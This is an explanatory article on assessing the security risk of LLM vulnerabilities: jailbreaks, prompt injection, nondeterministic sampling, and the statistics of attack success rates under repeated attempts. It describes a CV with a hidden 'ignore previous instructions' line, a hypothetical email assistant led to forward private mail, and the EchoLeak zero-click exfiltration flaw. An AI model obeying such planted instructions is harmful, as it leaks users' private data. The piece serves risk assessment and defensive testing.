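# Why the security risk of large language model vulnerabilities is hard to assess

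## What it takes to turn a vulnerability into a risk estimate

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. People use a model directly, as a chatbot, or inside a product, where its output may start a web search, run code or send a message.

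Users have found ways to word requests that get past a model's refusals, and outsiders have found that text planted in a web page or an email can redirect a product that reads it. One screenshot is enough to show that such a failure can happen, but someone deciding whether to release the model or buy the product also needs to know how often it will happen once real attackers are trying, and how much damage it will do.

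### Vulnerability, severity and risk

Most definitions of *vulnerability* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describe a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit. Several add that the result violates the system's security policy. Applied to language models, a vulnerability is a property of a model, or of a system built on it, that lets someone cause behaviour its owner meant to prevent.

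A model on its own takes in bytes and returns bytes. A security vulnerability arises when another component of the system uses the model's output in a way that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the software company Red Hat advises analysts to look at the whole system.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Suppose a model refuses to tell a user how to build a weapon. If the user then asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains the procedure, and the model supplies working instructions, the second request is a jailbreak.

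A prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, that makes it follow an attacker instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model obeys, the candidate has steered a system without having access to it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning also applies "prompt injection" to a user who overrides the developer's instructions, and calls the CV kind "indirect". The narrower sense is more useful for estimating risk because it separates cases with different victims. The recruiter is both the user and the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the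 user is the attacker and the people harmed may never have used the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the example of someone who uses a jailbroken model to learn how to make a biological weapon.

A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. For language models, possible attackers include people who only send inputs, people who plant material in the training data, and dishonest employees of the developer. Testing against one kind of attacker gives little information about the risk from the others. The attack surface is all the routes by which an attacker's input can reach a system, and the threat model also determines which of these routes matter.

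Severity is how bad a vulnerability is if someone exploits it. Risk also includes how likely that is. NIST's entry *risk* mostly treats it as a function of adverse impact and likelihood, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Severity and risk can therefore differ greatly. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that could let a remote attacker extract data with a single crafted email, without the victim clicking on anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, but Microsoft patched it and said that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

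### How analysts assess an ordinary software flaw

A web shop's program might insert the text from its search box directly into a database command written in the language SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can then change the command, and may be able to read other customers' orders. This attack is called SQL injection, and security engineers have dealt with it for nearly thirty years.

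The process for handling such a flaw is fairly standard. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, lists the phases as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. To validate a report, an analyst repeats what the reporter did and sees whether it works. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* lists specificity about what is affected and steps to reproduce the problem as points in a report's favour, and vagueness about versions or the conditions an attacker would need as a point against it. The analyst then ranks the flaw against others waiting to be handled, usually with the help of a severity score.

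Next the vendor's developers isolate the flaw in the code. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* warns that a report often describes only one of several paths to the faulty code, and that other products may contain the same code. The developers change the code, test the change and distribute the new version, and the person who reported the flaw confirms that the fix works. For the search box the usual fix is a parameterised query, which passes the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command. CERT/CC calls such a fix remediation because it removes the vulnerability. Mitigation only reduces the vulnerability's impact, and CERT/CC regards it as at best a temporary measure.

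Even at the end of this process, the risk estimate is inexact, mostly because of uncertainty about the attackers, such as how many would have tried the search box. But it takes only an afternoon to establish that the flaw exists, which versions have it, and whether the patch removed it.

### Where a language model departs from this

The procedure relies on four assumptions about the search box. First, typing the same text twice gives the same result. Second, the cause of the vulnerability sits in an identifiable piece of code. Third, the shop has a specification, at least an implicit one, that customers must not see each other's orders, so anyone can tell whether a failure has occurred. Fourth, a correct fix removes the vulnerability. Language models break all four assumptions, though the third holds better for some attacks than for others.

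The same input can produce different results, because most products choose each token by a weighted random draw. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) therefore treats jailbreak testing as a statistical question of how often a model produces what it should refuse, whereas a test of ordinary software checks whether a flaw is present. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that researchers are also left unsure which version of a model they tested, because companies update many of their hosted models without announcing it.

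Nobody can trace a jailbreak to a line of code, because a model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Zingg and colleagues stress that there is no clear semantic link between the weights and what the model does. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers also almost always allow any input when they study attacks on language models. In earlier research on image classifiers, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which at least gave everyone the same problem to work on.

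Developers want to specify that their models should not produce harmful text, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues describe a case in which a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, yet the user has learned nothing and the exchange reveals no new weakness. Successful prompt injection is often easier to define, since the attacker usually wants a definite action, such as sending an email, and a tester can check whether it happened.

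The fourth assumption, that a fix removes the vulnerability, may be the one whose failure matters most. Developers can fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) or try to make it unlearn something, but Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that these methods do not reliably remove a vulnerability and sometimes only make it harder to find. Retraining from scratch is expensive, and even a retrained model generates new text by design, some of which may be unsafe. Sources disagree about how far prompt injection can be compared to a software flaw. NIST likens the underlying flaw to SQL injection, because an LLM receives data and instructions through the same channel. David C accepts the resemblance but thinks it is dangerous to rely on, because an LLM only predicts the next token and, unlike a database, has no way to separate data from instructions. He concludes that prompt injection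 may never be fully mitigated and that designers can only reduce its likelihood or impact. If that is right, what CERT/CC treats as a stopgap becomes the norm, and somebody has to estimate how much risk remains.

The ordinary procedure still works well for many flaws in AI products. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which draws on 2,888 reported vulnerabilities in 230 open-source LLM components, finds that most of those that look specific to language models are conventional weaknesses. A typical one is path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the permitted folder.

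### An email assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a user's incoming mail, searches old messages and sends mail in the user's name. The assistant should forward a message only when the user asks. An attacker sends the user an email with text telling the assistant to find private messages and forward them to an outside address. Later the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. The assistant reads the attacker's text along with the other mail and sometimes forwards the private messages.

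Willison reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had seen attacks of this family in a dozen products before EchoLeak. He describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to get data out, and the assistant has all three. As one remedy, David C recommends reducing the model's privileges, while it processes someone's text, to those of that person. A stranger has no right to forward the user's mail, so the model would have no access to the forwarding tool while reading a stranger's email. This would work, but the assistant would lose some of the convenience people buy it for.

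In a simple threat model for this example, the attacker is anyone who knows the user's email address and wants the user's private messages. They cannot see the model's weights or the assistant's instructions, but they can send as many emails as the spam filter lets through.

The estimate has to be about this assistant rather than the model inside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines a deployment by six elements: the model, how the system assembles its prompt, the data it can reach, its tools, its authority, and human oversight. Changing any one of these changes the risk. For example, if the assistant only drafted messages and the user had to press "send", most of the attacker's emails would presumably fail, even with the same model.

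Now let *a* stand for one kind of attack email, with a particular wording and disguise. Let *n* be the number of such emails that reach users in a year, *p* the chance that any one of them causes a forwarding, and *h* the average harm when it does. The expected harm per year is then the sum over all the kinds of attack:

$$R = \sum_a n_a \, p_a \, h_a$$

As an invented example, if attackers send 20,000 emails of one kind, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each success causes a $500 loss, we would expect 20 successes and a total loss of $10,000. Because the estimate is the product of these three figures, their errors multiply too. If each figure is too low by a factor of three, the estimate is too low by a factor of 27.

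The formula looks simple, but it needs five things that are hard to come by:

- The chance per attempt, *p*. One run of one email shows either a success or a failure, and *p* could be almost anything in between.
- The number of attempts, *n*. This depends on the attackers, who will send more once they hear that an email works. Persistence matters a good deal: the *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards around half the time when they have ten attempts.
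- The range of possible attacks, which is what the sum runs over. It includes wordings that no tester has thought of, and the worst of them may contribute most of the total.
- A correct verdict on success, because testers estimate *p* by counting successes. The assistant's log shows whether a message left for an outside address. It does not settle how to count a run in which the assistant forwarded a newsletter, or wrote the email and never sent it.
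- The harm per success, *h*. One forwarded message may be a lunch invitation and another the terms of a merger. Adding up the harms also assumes that each theft does fresh damage, which is false if the second email extracts the same messages as the first.

### The tests that supply the numbers

Most published tests concern the first of these, the chance that an attempt succeeds. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule. A benchmark for the email assistant might consist of 200 prepared emails, each with a goal such as "forward the message about salaries to this address", and a mock mailbox for the assistant to work in. A judge then decides whether each output counts as a successful attack. The judge can be a person, a rule (such as checking whether a message went to the address) or another model.

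The result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. Testers make one attempt per goal unless they state otherwise. If the assistant carried out 30 of the 200 goals, the ASR would be 15%.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a current example for jailbreaks. It tested eight models whose weights anyone can download on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The models received the requests as written, and again after they had been transformed with known jailbreak techniques, eleven of which counted towards the results. A group of LLM judges, calibrated against human verdicts, decided which responses violated the benchmark's written standard. The unsafe share was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the transformed ones. The 18.65% is an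 attack success rate averaged over models and techniques, and comparing it with the 11.08% baseline shows how much of it the techniques account for.

Red teaming is a search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. A red team testing the email assistant would send an email, look at what the assistant did, then reword the email and try again, rather than work through a fixed list. Its report would consist mainly of the emails that made the assistant fail.

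Some researchers estimate risk directly from these measurements. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) bases its risk assessment on the probability that an attack succeeds and an estimate of the damage. For the probability, it uses the ASR from its own experiments. For the damage, it suggests a severity score such as CVSS, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the email example, the ASR would stand in for *p* and the severity score for *h*, but the number of emails that attackers will send would have to come from another source.

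## Why one test is not enough when outputs are random

The email assistant in the previous section forwarded private messages only sometimes, even when the attacker sent the same email. This happened mainly because the software running a language model usually picks each token at random.

### How a model produces a token

Before each token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

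$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, a positive number that controls how random the output is. Dividing the scores by a small *T* widens the gaps between them, so the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. A large *T* narrows the gaps and gives unlikely tokens more probability.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example in which a customer-support assistant has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action:

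| Action | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

To draw a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches whose lengths are these probabilities, generates a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. At *T* = 1, the model looks up the order if the number is 0.5 and denies the request if it is 0.99. A deterministic algorithm generates the numbers from a starting value called the seed, so someone who controls the seed, the model and the machine can repeat a run exactly.

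The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model calculates new scores from the longer text. One unlikely draw near the start can therefore change everything after it. In the email assistant, a single token might determine whether the model writes a summary or starts a command to forward a message.

The success chance *p* of an input *x* is the total probability of all the outputs *y* that would count as a success (the set *S*):

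$$p(x) = \sum_{y \in S} \; \prod_{n} P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10<sup>94</sup> possible outputs of just 20 tokens. That is too many to check each one and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones, so testers have to run the same input many times and count how often the output is harmful.

### Variation at temperature zero

The formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so most software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to always take the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). On a shared server, this usually doesn't remove the randomness.

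The randomness starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after each addition. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come out as 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1.

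*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) identifies batching as the reason the order of additions varies when a model generates text. A server processes several users' requests together, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on how many requests are in the batch, so a user's result depends on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. He and Thinking Machines Lab also show that the variation does not come from the parallel cores of a graphics chip finishing at unpredictable times, as many people assume. They repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got the same result to the last bit.

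Horace He and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That code is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

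People who run a model on their own machines can now choose this option in more than one program. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for the serving engine SGLang. Outside testers of a commercial model cannot choose it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that identical inputs may give different outputs at temperature zero. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), Monteuuis, Chen and Petit sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

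Outputs can differ in wording without changing the safety verdict. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) varied the batch conditions for three small models at temperature zero and found that 0.51% of the automatic safety verdicts changed. After checking 63 candidate cases by hand, Kadadekar judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. In a rerun of 55 suspect cases, 22 verdicts flipped with the standard code and none with the batch-invariant code. Batching therefore looks like a minor source of variation in small models' refusals.

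More seriously, testing at temperature zero can misstate how often users at other temperatures get harmful answers. Suppose a reply depends on one decisive token, and each of ten prompts has a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer at *T* = 1. Testing at temperature zero would produce no harmful answers. If the chance were 80%, all ten answers would be harmful. *GYROval* cites a similar warning from the researcher Miller that lowering the temperature may reduce the noise in an estimate only by biasing it.

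Testers can no longer choose the temperature for many recent models. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to models from different companies, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer sets any temperature other than the default. An error message posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a GPT-5 model accepting only a temperature of 1. OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A tester who requests temperature zero there gets no error, and could easily report results for a setting that was never applied.

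### When a reproduction fails

*Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024) shows how the usual way of validating a bug report can fail with a language model. In one example, a prompt injection tells an application to answer "Secure" whatever its original instructions were. On the first try, the application answers "Insecure", and a tester used to SQL injection would conclude that the application is protected. Sending the same input several more times eventually produces "Secure".

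An attack that works can easily fail several times in a row. If it works 20% of the time, five attempts will all fail 33% of the time. If it works 5% of the time, they will all fail 77% of the time. Failed attempts are easier to interpret if the original report includes how often the attack worked. For example, if the report lists 4 successes in 20 attempts and an analyst gets none in 10, the analyst can calculate that this would happen about 11% of the time if the true rate were still 20%.

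A long run of failed attacks is better evidence that something has changed, but the change may not be a fix. Companies often update hosted models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues complained. Monteuuis and colleagues add that commercial models typically sit behind filters and classifiers whose design the companies don't disclose. If a company adjusts a filter to catch one wording of an attack, that wording stops working, but the model itself may be just as vulnerable to another wording as it was before. If the company later relaxes the filter because it blocks too many innocent requests, the old wording may work again.

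Two testers can also get different conditions under the same model name. Anthropic, for example, has a rule about how developers must handle the model's earlier reasoning when they continue a conversation, but for Claude Fable 5.1 it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Once a model is withdrawn, outsiders can't repeat the test or check the finding at all. OpenAI, for instance, announced that it would shut down one of its GPT-5.2 chat models on August 10, 2026.

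The output of a product like the email assistant also varies with factors such as the contents of the mailbox, the results of a search and the time of day. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed cannot keep a web page from changing. To repeat such a test properly, a tester needs to save everything the model received, including what its tools returned.

### How often the verdict changes

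Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary with temperature and random seed. The experiment used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 harmful prompts, 491 from the benchmark AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. None of the prompts used a jailbreak technique. Each model answered each prompt under 20 configurations (four temperatures with five seeds each), producing 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

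Larsen says a prompt "flips" if its responses don't all get the same label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that flipped, first across the five seeds at each temperature and then across all 20 configurations.

| Model | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
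| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

The verdict changed at least once for between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Higher temperatures made the verdicts less stable but did not make the models more compliant overall. The rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, though Larsen suspects this is partly because the answers became less coherent.

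Some flips are less alarming than they sound. A change from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip, and when Larsen grouped partial answers with refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability was also concentrated in requests where it is debatable whether an answer does any harm. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses agreed, and 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests met that definition, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

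The judge causes some of the flips too. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text under all five seeds for 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero were judge noise. The same check on Llama found only one such case in 643. When Larsen kept only the responses on which a second judge agreed, the flip rate for the two models that both judges had labelled fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The difference was not necessarily all noise, because discarding disputed responses also discards real borderline behaviour.

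Larsen then measured how reliable a single test is. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the label of a single response matched the majority label of the 20 responses 92.5% of the time. At a fixed temperature, single responses were compared with the majority of five, and the match rate was 98.7% at *T* = 0 and 90.3% at *T* = 1. Using three responses instead of one at *T* = 1 raised the match rate to 94.8%.

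These agreement figures are probably somewhat too high, since the response being checked is itself one of the five or 20 that determine the majority label. A bigger problem is that the majority label is the wrong target for risk assessment. If a model refuses a request 17 times out of 20 and complies three times, a single test that shows a refusal agrees with the majority label, but an attacker would be more interested in the three times the model complied.

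The percentages may also be quite different for a current commercial system under attack, because Larsen tested no frontier models and no jailbreaks.

### What a number of tests can show

If each run of an input succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the number of successes in *n* runs follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ successes}) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The natural estimate of *p* is the observed share, *k*/*n*. If the attack email makes the assistant forward messages once in 20 runs, the estimate is 5%.

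A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimated success rate is. The textbook method adds and subtracts about two standard errors, √(*p̂*(1−*p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the estimate and *n* is the number of attempts. This method fails badly when successes are rare. For example, with no successes the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero, as if the attack could never work. Monteuuis and colleagues therefore use the Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0 and 1.

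Another option is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For 95% confidence, its upper limit is the value of *p* at which the probability of *k* or fewer successes is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which the probability of *k* or more successes is 2.5%. Under the binomial assumptions, intervals made this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. For one success in 20 runs, the interval is 0.13% to 24.9%. The attack might work about once in 800 attempts or one time in four, which would be very different situations for the company that sells the assistant.

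If there are no successes, only the upper limit is of interest. All *n* runs fail with probability (1−*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and setting this equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% limit:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No successes in 300 runs therefore still allows a rate of about 1%. (The two-sided interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail, gives 1.2%.)

The same formula shows how many tests it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success:

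| True success rate | Chance that a single test shows nothing | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 of the 20,000 attack emails succeeded, for a total loss of $10,000. A tester who ran the email 300 times would most likely see no successes. From this, the tester could conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for up to about 200 successes and a loss of $100,000. Lowering that limit to the true rate would take about 3,000 runs without a success. That result is unlikely, because an attack with that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts.

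### Repeated sampling in practice

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this approach to whole models. The method, APST, borrows from reliability engineering, where engineers stress a component to make its faults show up sooner. It runs the same prompts many times and estimates the probability of failure per response.

Broadwater took about 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories, and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The first round imitated an ordinary benchmark, with three responses per prompt at temperature 0. A safe response scored 1, a response that neither refused clearly nor gave harmful help scored 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one scored 0. The second round used 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20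 at 0.8, and any response that was not both safe and coherent counted as a failure.

In the first round, the four models' average scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. In the second, all four failed some of the time, and none had a low failure rate in every category. Broadwater gives the most detail for two models at temperature zero, with 9,000 responses each:

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
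| Score in the first round | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful responses | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No clear refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Gibberish | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Broadwater concludes that two models with nearly the same benchmark score can differ by a factor of 2.5 in how often they fail, which would mean about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. The factor depends a lot on what counts as a failure. It is 4.3 for harmful responses alone and 11.4 for harmful responses and missing refusals, excluding gibberish.

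Repetition probably did not reveal the difference, though. Collecting 100 responses per prompt instead of three makes the estimate more precise but does not change the expected share of failures. If we apply the first round's scoring to the second round's labels, Gemma gets about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Gemma's 0.978 came from the same prompts at the same temperature, and with roughly 270 responses, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A difference in how the two rounds were scored seems a more likely explanation for much of it.

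Running each prompt many times reveals which ones fail occasionally. A prompt with a 5% failure rate has an 86% chance of getting through three runs without a failure, but only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100. As expected, the share of prompts that never failed was lower in the second round for every model. Occasional failures matter because an attacker can find such a prompt and keep sending it.

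The effect of temperature was irregular. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at *T* = 0 to about 3% at *T* = 0.8, while the other three models changed little. Greedy decoding tends to make text repetitive, which might explain some of the gibberish at *T* = 0. A test at *T* = 0 doesn't reliably show either the best or the worst case.

### Trials that are not independent

The calculations above assume that the runs are independent. Broadwater notes that repeated responses may be correlated, for example through shared server conditions, and that the uncertainty estimates would then be too low. In the extreme case, a fully deterministic set-up at temperature zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so 300 runs provide no more information than one and don't support the 1% limit.

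Weaker correlation between runs reduces the effective number of runs by less. Suppose a tester does the 300 runs in 30 sessions of ten, and runs within a session have a correlation of 0.2 because they share a server and its load. A standard approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m*−1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per session and *ρ* is the correlation. This gives 300/2.8, or about 107 effective runs. With no successes, the upper limit is then roughly 2.8% instead of 1%.

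Differences between prompts cause the same kind of problem on a larger scale. Imagine a model that always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 5%, but running one randomly chosen prompt 59 times has only a 5% chance of revealing a failure. Running 59 different prompts once each has a 95% chance. More generally, if a tester draws *P* prompts at random from some large collection and runs each one *N* times, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

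$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{P} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{PN}$$

Here *σ*² is the variance of the true failure rate across prompts, and the bar means an average over prompts. More runs per prompt shrink only the second term.

If the 9,000 responses behind Gemma's 19.5% were independent draws, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points. But they came from only 90 prompts. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the standard error for prompts of this kind in general would be 4.2 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. Broadwater's confidence intervals for comparing temperatures account for the repeated prompts by resampling whole prompts.

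The best way to divide a fixed number of tests therefore depends on the question. To estimate a model's average failure rate on some collection of prompts, testers do better to run many prompts once each, so the usual benchmark practice is defensible for that purpose. Finding out whether one particular attack email works requires running that email many times. A tester of a hosted product should also spread the runs over days or weeks, because 300 runs in one afternoon may all test the same version of the model and its filters.

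## Repeated attempts and rare failures at scale

A tester can try an attack email many times to see how often it works. An attacker can also repeat it, and one who wants a single confidential message needs it to work only once.

### The retry formula

As in the previous section, *N* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p* all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

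$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and about a 98% chance in 400 (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026).

The chance that an attack succeeds at least once depends on whether we count attempts against all users or against one. If attackers send 20,000 emails that each work with a probability of 1 in 1,000, at least one user will almost certainly lose messages. A particular user who receives 50 of those emails has a 4.9% chance of losing messages.

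The chance of at least one success also differs from the expected number of successes, *Np*. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model gives an average of one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

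Angell and colleagues also measured the effect of repeated attempts on real models. They sent each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, 10,000 times to five small open models at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer in a single response with greedy decoding, and the share that got at least one in the 10,000 responses.

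| Model | Single response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may be judge error, since one wrong verdict among 10,000 responses is enough to count a request as a failure. Still, a model's score on one response was a poor guide to its score after 10,000. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the same score on one response but were ten points apart after 10,000.

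### Why the average is not enough

Putting a published ASR into the retry formula as *p* doesn't give the correct ASR@N, the share of attack goals achieved at least once in *N* attempts, because the goals differ in difficulty.

Suppose a benchmark has an ASR of 1%. If every prompt has a 1% chance of success, ASR@100 is about 63%. If 1% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, ASR@100 and ASR@1,000,000 are both 1%.

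These two cases are the extremes. If attempts are independent and goal *i* has success probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N*</sup> over the goals. Each term rises steeply with *p<sub>i</sub>* at first and then flattens, so spreading the probabilities out while keeping their average fixed can only lower ASR@N. An ASR of 1% is therefore consistent with any ASR@100 between 1% and 63%.

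A test with one attempt per goal cannot narrow this range, however many goals it includes, because about 1% of attempts would succeed in both cases. The previous section recommended that design for estimating an average, but predicting ASR@N requires at least a few attempts on each goal, to see whether the successes cluster on the same goals.

### Predicting ASR@N from a small test

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER for making this prediction. They assume that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*:

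$$f(p) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,\Gamma(\beta)}\; p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers (for a positive whole number *n*, Γ(*n*) = (*n* − 1)!). The average of *p* is *α*/(*α* + *β*). A small *α* means many goals have success probabilities close to zero.

The share of goals that survive *N* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> over this distribution. The integral has an exact solution, which simplifies when *N* is large:

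$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The table shows this calculation for *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, values Feng and colleagues use in a simulation. The last column shows what would happen if every goal had the average success probability of 9.1%.

| *N* | ASR@N, exact | ASR@N, approximate | If all goals were alike |
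|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −69% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 89% | 100% |

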